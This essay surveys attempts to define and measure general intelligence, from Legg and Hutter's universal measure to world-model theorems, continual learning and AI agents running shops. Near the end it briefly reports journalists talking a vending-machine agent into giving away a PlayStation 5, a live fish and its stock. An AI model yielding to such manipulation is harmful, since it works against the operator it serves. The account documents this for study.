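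Leike and Hutter chose the weights so that an obedient agent assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to the threatening environment and ε/(1 + ε) to everything else, where ε can be as small as one likes. If the maximum total reward is 1 and ε is 0.01, disobeying is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if it would earn the maximum in a world without the threat. AIXI will therefore keep wiping as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 from it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior under which AIXItl takes no actions.

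An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary version of the measure. The ordinary AIXI can score close to zero on a version that puts nearly all the weight on a single environment. That environment gives no reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first move, and the maximum reward if it starts with any other. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some version of the measure. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

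Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, but it is difficult to define a natural one well enough to rule them out. Requiring that a machine can imitate some standard machine with a short added program would not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs at most 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. Also requiring that the standard machine can imitate the chosen machine with a short program would exclude more machines, but someone would still have to justify the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by rating machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that the ratings do not converge.

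Another of their theorems is more troubling because it doesn't require a strange machine. If two agents ever get different scores, each of them beats the other in some computable environment. Such an environment can give no reward until the two first act differently, then reward one of them forever and the other never. So no agent is better than another in every environment, and putting enough weight on the right environment will reverse any ranking.

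Fairly little remains objective. Once someone fixes the machine, every agent has a definite score. Whichever machine is chosen, AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, though not of those it never tries. More exploration would help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine, but it has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration improves the agent but doesn't make the measure's weights any less arbitrary.

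In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) tried to avoid weights by treating environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. A single environment cannot settle the comparison, since an agent that ignores its observations can match any other agent's score there by blindly repeating its moves. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any voting rule that satisfies two modest fairness conditions, unless one voter decides everything. Suitable rules do exist for infinitely many voters. They rely on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters win. Someone still has to choose among the many free ultrafilters, which mathematicians have proved exist but cannot write down.

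### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel had already taken a different approach in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). Humans and practical AI systems are partly general and partly specialised for the goals and environments they usually meet, and he wanted a definition that reflected this. The version in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines an agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" as

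Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment (this γ is not a discount factor). The term τ is 1 if T is a sensible time period for judging that goal and 0 otherwise. For example, ten seconds would be too short for baking a cake. V is the agent's expected reward over T. The agent is goal-conditioned, so it doesn't have to discover its task from the rewards.

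Suppose that laundry has a weight of 0.5 in a typical home, cooking 0.3 and repairs 0.2. A robot that does laundry perfectly and nothing else scores 0.5, and one that manages 0.7 on every task scores 0.7. In a laundrette, where laundry might have a weight of 0.9, the specialist would score higher, by 0.9 to 0.7. Choosing weights to suit the setting seems more sensible than basing them on how many bits it takes to describe each task.

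Goertzel also defined an "efficient" version, which divides each term by the computing resources used. If the generalist needs 10 units for every job and the laundry robot needs 2, their scores at home become 0.07 and 0.25, so the specialist again scores higher. Legg and Hutter opposed building efficiency into the definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Dividing by resources also means that an agent that earns 1% of the reward with a thousandth of the resources scores ten times as high as one that earns all of it. It seems better to report ability and efficiency separately.

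Goertzel's third measure, "intellectual breadth", is how evenly an agent's successes are spread across goals and environments. It uses entropy, which is zero if all the success is in one goal and environment and rises as the success spreads out. If resource use is equal, a robot that scores 0.1 at every household job has the same breadth as one that scores 0.7. This separates generality from level of ability, whereas a single total combines them.

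The drawback of this approach is that someone has to choose ν and γ, and so has to judge which goals matter. One could estimate the weights from what people do, but a hospital robot and a farm robot would then need different tests, and both tests would reflect only current human activities. Such weights would give little or no importance to goals that first arise later, which are the ones that best separate a general agent from a well-prepared one. Legg and Hutter's weights, by contrast, cover every computable environment.

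### Two assessments from 2026

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six kinds of definition, based on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to environments, efficient learning (as in François Chollet's measure) and prediction. Chen judges them by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a good definition should be close to the word's ordinary meaning, exact, useful to science and simple.

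Chen groups Legg and Hutter's definition with those that define intelligence as adaptation, and objects that adaptation is too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and some viruses infect many species, yet few people would call them intelligent. This is a fair objection to defining intelligence as adaptation, but it doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, because a tardigrade copes with a few harsh conditions and would fail in nearly all of the environments in the sum. Chen also objects that adaptation is about responding to the present and neglects planning, but the playground slide example shows that the formula rewards planning.

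Two of Chen's other points are stronger. Nobody can list every combination of environment and task, so any actual test will be biased towards the ones its designers included. And people differ in how much they care about a reward. Someone may play a puzzle game for fun and ignore the score, while a machine may play only for the score, so comparing their scores would be unfair. The second problem also affects universal intelligence, because Υ is high only for agents that pursue the reward on offer. A brilliant robot whose terminal goal was folding napkins would score poorly in most environments, because it would fold napkins instead of pursuing the reward.

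Chen proposes that intelligence combines accurate prediction of the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This definition places more emphasis on what happens inside the agent. But an agent may predict the weather well and people badly, so an overall score still requires deciding which predictions count for more. Measuring benefit also requires a standard, which reintroduces goals or rewards.

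Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning unless one specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a resource budget. The paper lists nine requirements for an AGI, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness. Breadth means reaching a set standard on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution.

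The general point is sound, but several of the proofs show less than the paper claims. To prove that generality depends on the distribution, Majumdar compares a distribution containing only a task that an agent does well with one containing only a task that it does badly. The agent passes on the first and fails on the second. But nobody would describe success on a single task as general intelligence, so this doesn't show that an agent could pass on one broad distribution and fail on another.

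The paper also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make a system lose its status. The proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and an agent fails on 1%. Moving 4% of the probability onto tasks it fails would raise its failure rate to at most 5%, so it would still pass. Only an agent already at the limit is as fragile as the paper suggests. The theorem against universal robustness has a similar flaw, because its proof works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

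Majumdar argues that no program can decide for every agent whether it is an AGI, and that an agent therefore cannot certify itself. The argument uses Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs do. However, if the list of tasks is finite and every run has a time limit, a program could settle the question by running the agent on every task. If the supply of tasks is endless, certainty may be impossible, but testing an agent on a random sample would still provide good evidence about it.

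Majumdar accepts that a claim of generality can be meaningful if it fixes a distribution over environments or limits which distributions are allowed. Legg and Hutter's measure meets this condition by fixing one, though Leike and Hutter's results show how arbitrary the choice of machine behind it is. Limiting the distributions may be more useful in practice. We could compare two agents under every distribution that a reasonable person might defend, and call one more general only if it scores higher under all of them. For the specialist and the generalist in the first example, we would have to decide whether any reasonable distribution could give a single environment more than 70% of the total weight.

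## How does pursuing many goals differ from performing many tasks?

Legg and Hutter contrasted the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless because its engineers had built the game into the hardware. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Deep Blue began as a project to design a chip that generated chess moves. The team used a database of master games to tune other chips that scored positions. The machine could evaluate 200 million positions per second, but if bishops started moving like knights, it would keep generating moves that the new rules forbid.

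Many commentators concluded after the match that chess doesn't require intelligence, since a simple search and a massive database had been enough to win. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls this moving the goalposts, because people stop treating a problem as a test of intelligence once a machine solves it. Changing the rules is a fairer test. It would also expose a person who had memorised good moves without understanding the game.

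A machine that could play chess, drive, translate and diagnose illnesses would be harder to dismiss than one that could only play chess, but whether its range of skills is a sign of general intelligence depends on how it acquired them. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two approaches. In a task-based approach, developers train a system for each task separately. Ngo compares this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a different appliance for each job. In a generalisation-based approach, a system takes on new tasks with little or no training for them, by drawing on what it has learned elsewhere.

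Suppose one manufacturer trains a separate program for each of 100 chores and installs them all in one robot. A rival trains its robot on 30 chores, and the robot works out how to do the other 70. Both robots score 100 out of 100, so telling them apart requires testing them on a new chore. Ngo thought the first, task-based approach could achieve a lot where data are plentiful. It is less promising for a job like running a company, where a decision can take years to show its full effects and nobody can collect a million practice runs.

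### Breadth of performance

Many definitions of AGI require a system to perform a broad range of tasks well. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* summarises a scale from Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which compares a system with people skilled at each task, over a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes thinking about one's own thinking. A system that beats half of these people is a "competent AGI", one that beats 90% is an "expert AGI", and one that beats all of them is superintelligent. Because physical tasks don't count, a system could reach the top of the scale without being able to load a dishwasher. The group's 2025 update still placed existing systems at "emerging", below "competent".

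*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that underlies many intelligence tests, and weights them equally. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57% describes the state of AI in 2025.

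Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% for processing speed would get nine points towards AGI even if it could retain nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is stricter. It would give GPT-5 a total of zero because the model scored zero for long-term memory storage.

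*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A better average would not fix this gap. A household robot could pass separate tests of knowledge, reasoning, vision and memory, and still never lay the table when told only "we have guests tonight".

A fixed list of tasks also encourages developers to train for those tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose defining generality as a model's expected score on a task drawn from an open-ended range. They imagine engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who assumes that only handball and badminton matter builds a robot that fails at polo, while one who optimises for all three games builds a robot that can play them all. But the example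 doesn't test whether the second robot could play a game that its engineer hadn't prepared it for.

Dhar and colleagues also propose to measure generality by how tightly a model's successes cluster on a scale of difficulty, with tighter clustering counting as greater generality. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. A measure of generality can reasonably ignore the level of ability, but it should not give a model a lower score for solving harder problems.

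### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task by giving it enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. This measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on.

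Suppose two robots learn to use an unfamiliar coffee machine, and both eventually succeed nine times out of ten. One needed five attempts to learn and the other needed 50,000. They would score equally on a test of final performance, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure, unless its makers had already programmed it with the machine's instructions. This efficiency in learning is different from the efficient use of computing resources, which Legg and Hutter left out of their definition. Their measure does favor fast learning to some extent, because an agent receives less reward while it is still finding out what to do.

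Chollet's measure clearly separates the two robots with 100 chores, because the one that worked out 70 chores for itself needed less preparation for each. But the measure doesn't count skills a system already has, so a robot that arrived knowing how to do everything in the house would score badly despite being extremely useful. A robot that learns separate skills quickly also may not be able to combine them, as in the earlier example of the mug and the plate.

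### Achieving goals

In most tests, someone else fixes the goal, the setting and the scoring before the system starts. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes goal-directed behaviour more broadly, as an agent's ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. The paper notes that one large benchmark of agents' skills covers planning and self-correction but never puts the agents in an interactive environment. An agent can do well on such a test without having to deal with the results of its own actions.

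Goals can also be combined in too many ways to list. A robot that knows 20 chores could receive 1,860,480 different instructions to do five of them in a particular order. Adding conditions such as "unless the baby is asleep", or alternatives such as "clean either the floor or the windows", produces vastly more. Nobody can train a robot on every one of these instructions, so it has to work out what to do from the goal.

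One could still call every goal in every environment a "task". Universal intelligence would then be a weighted average over tasks, like the test scores above, but there would be infinitely many tasks and the agent's designers would have no list of them. A high score on a finite list of tasks is evidence of this wider ability, and stronger evidence when the tasks are varied, new to the system, and long enough to require several steps.

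### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that researchers should stop aiming for generality. It sorts definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do things or only be able to learn them, and by which things count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. It rejects Legg and Hutter's definition because strong performance in all computable environments is impossible with finite resources. It also rejects definitions based on human abilities, on the grounds that humans are not general either.

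Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player ever. Chess programs are much stronger than Carlsen, and writing one isn't particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and people don't notice how much lies outside that range.

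The example shows that people are weak at chess, but not that they are narrow. Carlsen would cope with a change in the rules as well as Kasparov would.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good option by trying one at a time, sometimes using earlier results to choose the next. The theorem says that all such algorithms do equally well after any given number of tries, not counting repeats, when their performance is averaged equally over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options. It doesn't account for how much computing an algorithm needs to choose its next try.

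For example, suppose a robot is looking for a sponge in three drawers, each of which may or may not contain one, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. Whichever drawer the robot opens first, it finds a sponge in four of the eight. If that drawer is empty, four arrangements remain, and whichever drawer it opens next, it finds a sponge in two of them. Starting with the drawer beside the sink is therefore no better than starting with the one full of paperwork. In a real house it is better, because people keep sponges near sinks, which makes some arrangements more likely than others.

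The theorem implies that a successful learner must suit the problems it faces. It doesn't favour specialists, because they also do no better than average when every assignment counts equally. Real problems share many regularities. For example, objects usually stay where people put them, and similar actions tend to have similar effects. A learner that exploits these regularities can do well on a very wide range of real problems without doing well on every conceivable one.

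Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a robot that has learned to grip a mug needs little extra practice to grip a bottle. They accept that learning one task can help with another that shares its structure, but add that unrelated tasks can compete for a network's capacity and make it worse at each. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry would match a specialist at proteins.

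Goldfeder and colleagues may be right about problems like protein folding, which have a clear measure of success and plenty of data. But many goals require several specialities. Getting a house ready for guests might involve cooking, cleaning, shopping and guessing which guests dislike each other. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists into larger systems and engineering the coordination between them. But for a goal that nobody anticipated, the coordinator would have to decide which specialists to use and in what order, which requires much of the general ability they hoped to do without.

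Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument in December 2025, accusing its proponents of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The two argued that a human brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

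Goldfeder and colleagues answered that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains could in principle learn anything computable, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports this. A panel with 100 switches has about 10³⁰ settings, and any rule for which settings turn on a lamp is a possible thing to learn. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorising about 10³⁰ separate answers. However, no machine could learn such a rule either, and nobody would want it to.

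Much of this dispute is about the word "general". In Hassabis's sense, a laptop with unlimited time and memory would be as general as a brain, which makes the word almost useless for comparing them. Goldfeder and colleagues attack a sense in which nothing could ever be general. Neither side denies that people can do a much wider range of things than Deep Blue.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which is also very broad. It could learn to surpass humans at anything they do, and learn useful tasks that humans cannot do at all, though Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. The remaining disagreement is about engineering and measurement. They would rather build many specialists than one generalist, and would measure how quickly a system learns new skills rather than what it can already do.

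### Why an agent with many goals needs a world model

A mathematical result shows more precisely how flexible agents differ from collections of skills. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain a model of its environment, however it was trained. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because a machine can keep sensing and reacting to the world itself, but the proof shows that this account is incomplete for such agents. A world model needs to capture only the features of the world that matter for its purpose, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

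The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that the probabilities of what happens next never change. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is not true of a real kitchen, where a smashed mug stays smashed. Finally, it assumes that the agent is goal-conditioned and deterministic, so it always acts the same way given the same goal and history.

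The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. These can be combined into sequences, such as "go to the kitchen, then start the dishwasher", and alternatives, such as "fix the machine or alert an engineer". The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.25, the agent must have at least a 60% chance of success.

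Suppose a dishwasher's start button works 70% of the time, and we want to find out whether the robot knows this. We ask it to press the button ten times, and to choose one of two goals by raising an arm before it starts. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds when the machine starts at most r times, and if it raises its right arm, it succeeds when the machine starts more than r times. We then repeat the request with different values of r.

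| r | Chance of at most r starts | Chance of more than r starts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right arm |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left arm |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left arm |

The best possible robot switches arms at r = 7, so we can estimate the button's reliability as 7/10 without pressing it or looking inside the robot. A worse robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely goal if that goal is at least half as likely as the other. This is true at r = 6 and 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the robot may switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate will lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every action, state and outcome produces a complete model of the environment.

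If p is the true probability of an outcome, Richens and colleagues proved that the error in its estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the dishwasher button, with δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.10 at depth 50 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Long goals require so much knowledge that even a rather incompetent agent must have a good model. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its error is still at most 0.065 at depth 1,000.

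The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the dishwasher floods the kitchen once in every 1,000 uses, the possible error at depth 1,000 with δ = 0.2 is about 0.0016, which is larger than the 0.001 probability of a flood. A robot could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned that floods happen.

The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose a second button starts the dishwasher 20% of the time. A robot that only has to start it at the next step will press the first button, but it would do the same if that button worked 30% or 99% of the time. Its choices show only which button is more reliable. Richens and colleagues proved that even an agent that is perfect at all such one-step goals need not have a world model. This is the clearest difference their result shows between performing tasks and pursuing goals, because a machine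 can be perfect at a very long list of one-step tasks without knowing how likely its actions are to work.

They also tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked as long as the agent did well on average.

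An agent "contains" a model here in the sense that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Even an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would count, though nobody could fill it in without knowing how the environment works. The theorem also allows for model-free training, in which an agent learns which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model, but it implies that any general agent trained this way will have acquired a model anyway. This could also explain how agents take on goals that nobody trained them for, because a good enough model can in principle support planning for any well-defined goal.

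### Hidden states and random choices

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two arms every time and achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but no one could infer anything from its choices.

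Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough. Suppose we ask the robot to choose between making the button work several times in a row and seeing it fail once. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.7³, or 0.34, which is higher than the 0.30 chance of one failure, so the best possible robot chooses the successes. If we require four in a row, the chance is only 0.24, so it chooses the failure. From these two choices we can work out that the button's reliability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

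The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see what state it is in, even if all states look identical, because the goals concern the true states and have no time limit. The agent can use its knowledge of the probabilities to choose the likelier goal at the first step, then move at random until it has visited the right state often enough. It may never find out that it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes, and might also fail if the agent had limited time. Real agents usually care about both what they observe and how long they take, so we learn little from this extension about what a robot with a poor camera must know.

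### How much one goal requires

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) write in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the class of goals in the original theorem "feels unnatural", and that succeeding at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual probabilities. This criticism is fair, because choosing an arm in the dishwasher example is really making a forecast, and a robot could be very good at housework without being good at such forecasts.

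They instead considered an agent that maximises one reward, and asked how much its policy reveals about its environment. The reward depends only on the state, and the agent always takes the same action in the same state. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, almost all of them have exactly one best policy, and each policy is best in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is best therefore reduces the range of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, or n log₂ m bits of information.

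In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, specifying which action to take in each state requires about 46 bits. A full description of the environment requires 1,900 probabilities, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 19 that can vary freely. An agent with a single goal may therefore know very little about its world, while an agent that can reach every goal of great depth must have a good estimate of all 1,900.

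The 46 bits also don't amount to a model that can make forecasts. An agent that maximises reward over a single step has just as many, provided that it could start in any state. These bits reveal which action is best in each state but don't give the probability of any particular outcome. The result applies only to perfect agents without memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave imperfect ones to future work.

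### New goals and new environments

Legg and Hutter's definition requires a wide range of environments as well as a wide range of goals. Richens and colleagues concluded that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals in the same environment. They reached this conclusion by comparing their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

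Suppose a dishwasher's light and motor always come on at the same time. A robot pursuing any goal in that kitchen only needs to know that they come on together. If someone removes the bulb, the robot also needs to know whether the light controls the motor, the motor controls the light, or a switch controls both. A robot that could achieve every possible goal in its own kitchen might still be unable to start the dishwasher next door.

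## What does the real world demand that a game does not?

A house is an open setting, meaning nobody can list all its situations and goals in advance. Chess is closed because its rules fix every legal move and every way to win. Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that benchmarks often measure competence in closed worlds, while human intelligence shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is partial and norms are ambiguous. They consider good benchmark scores probably necessary for a claim of general intelligence, but not sufficient.

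Some games are harder than chess in ways that resemble real life. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and in StarCraft, the game continues while a player thinks. But an ordinary kitchen or shop combines many such difficulties.

### Difficulties that chess leaves out

A chess program is given the whole board, but Luna, an AI agent that manages a small shop in San Francisco for the company Andon Labs, has to check the floor through photographs. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a shop worker to remove it.

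A game can also be restarted. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A robot that needed 20 minutes to clean a kitchen would take about 186 years to practise that many times, and anything it broke in one attempt would still be broken in the next. Even the simulated island where Claude agents amused themselves reset every hour.

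Mistakes are more serious when the environment can't be reset. Leike and Hutter's exploring agent does well in the long run only because it tries actions that it expects to be harmful. That is acceptable in Go, where the worst outcome is a lost game, but not in a driverless car, which could drive off a cliff.

The world also changes while the agent is thinking. A language model that takes ten seconds to decide is fast enough to order stock but too slow to drive a car, which covers 278 metres in that time at 100 km/h. Conditions change over longer periods too. After a family gets a dog, a floor that the robot could safely mop at speed may have the dog asleep on it.

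In the real world, other people may deliberately change the conditions an agent faces. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI agent that ran a vending machine into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A chess opponent also tries to win but can only move pieces, while the journalists could make up any story they liked.

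Feedback in the real world is often late, and some of it never arrives. A shop manager who orders the wrong stock may not notice for weeks, and will never hear from the people who looked in the window and kept walking. It can take a researcher years to learn whether they chose a good direction.

Finally, goals may be vague. Andon Labs gave Luna a credit card, internet access and the job of opening a shop, but didn't specify what to sell or to whom. Goals may also change partway through a task. If the guests cancel while the robot is laying the table, it should stop, and perhaps put the fish back in the freezer without being told.

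### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that in many problems the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. The agent can't store the right action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations. An approximation that suits one part of the world will be wrong in another and go out of date as the world changes. Javed and Sutton concluded that the agent should keep learning for as long as it operates.

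This can help even in a world that never changes. Suppose a robot pushes a laundry basket around a house that is half carpet and half tiles. The basket needs 9 units of force on carpet and 1 on tiles, but the robot can't see the floor and can store only one number. If it can never change that number, its average error will be 4 units whichever value between 1 and 9 it chooses.

Now suppose that after each push the robot moves its number halfway towards the force that was needed. When it crosses from tiles to carpet, its error is about 8 units on the first push and halves with each push after that, so the errors add up to about 16. If it makes 20 pushes before the floor changes again, its average error is only 0.8. A robot with a floor sensor and memory for two numbers would not need to keep adjusting, so the argument depends on the agent being unable to sense and store everything it needs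 to know about its world.

Bigger computers may not solve the problem, because they are part of the world too. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) describes a further difficulty. An agent is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this hypothesis. Earlier work limited the agent by hand, for instance by restricting its memory. This paper instead represents the agent as a small machine running inside a universal computer along with its environment. It proves that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is in the same position as one that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many states.

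Although the proof shows that the limit always exists, it matters little for some goals. A thermostat is tiny compared with a house but can keep it warm because nearly everything it leaves out is irrelevant to that goal. An agent with many goals can ignore much less. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) describe its task as choosing what information to take in, keep and discard. They add that existing artificial tests of this ability change their conditions in unnatural ways, so success on them may not carry over to the real world.

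### Forgetting the old and failing to learn the new

Neural networks are poor at lifelong learning for two reasons. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases something learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits, and it learned every sum. They then taught it to add two. After a single round of training on the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. The network stored both sets of sums in the same adjustable numbers, called weights, and training on the second set changed those weights without preserving the answers to the first.

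The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Developers of language models can do this because they keep their training data, but a robot that learns from years of video may not have enough storage to keep it.

The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn new things, whether or not it remembers the old. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues studied it with a long series of simple tasks, and published the final version of the work as *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then moved on to another pair, keeping most of its weights. It got 89% of test pictures right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a much simpler linear model. The later pairs were no harder, so the drop showed that the network had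 become worse at learning.

One cause is that many of the network's units stop responding to anything, so training can no longer change them. The remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed, continual backpropagation, replaces such units as training goes on. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running average of

|output of the unit| × sum of |weights leading out of it|

A unit with a low average contributes little to the next layer. Periodically, the algorithm picks a few of the least useful units and gives them new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that they don't disturb what the network already does, and protects them from replacement until they have time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning throughout the series. The method also helped a simulated four-legged robot keep learning to walk as the floor's friction changed.

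In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The experiments with pairs of photographs don't establish that, because they tested how well the network learned each new pair, not how well it remembered the old ones. Replacing idle units could even make forgetting worse. For example, if a household robot needed a unit only for Christmas decorations, the algorithm could replace that unit by July because it had been idle. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

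### Notes instead of new weights

Most language-model agents of 2026 do not change their weights while they work. They rely on their context, which is the text a model can take in at once, and on notes they save in files and search later. On this view, an agent does not need to retrain on last month's experience if it can read the notes it took then.

The definition of an agent allows this. A policy π(a | h) chooses actions based on the whole history, so even a fixed policy can learn as its history grows. AIXI learns this way. The island agents also improved by keeping notes, without any change to their weights.

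Notes also avoid catastrophic forgetting, since writing a new page doesn't erase an old one. People can read and correct notes, too. But the agent has to write down the right thing and look it up at the right moment. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

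Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Someone could write Luna a note saying that the object on the floor is an electrical cover, but it would be much harder to explain to a robot in writing how firmly to hold a wet glass. For office work, where most knowledge is already text, notes may replace much of the learning in the weights. The case for changing the weights is stronger for physical skills, and for judgement that people acquire through practice and can't fully explain.

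### Running a shop

Running a shop is a convenient test because it involves nearly all these difficulties and performance can be measured by the bank balance. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model searched for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers over a messaging service, while people stocked the fridge. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and when a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

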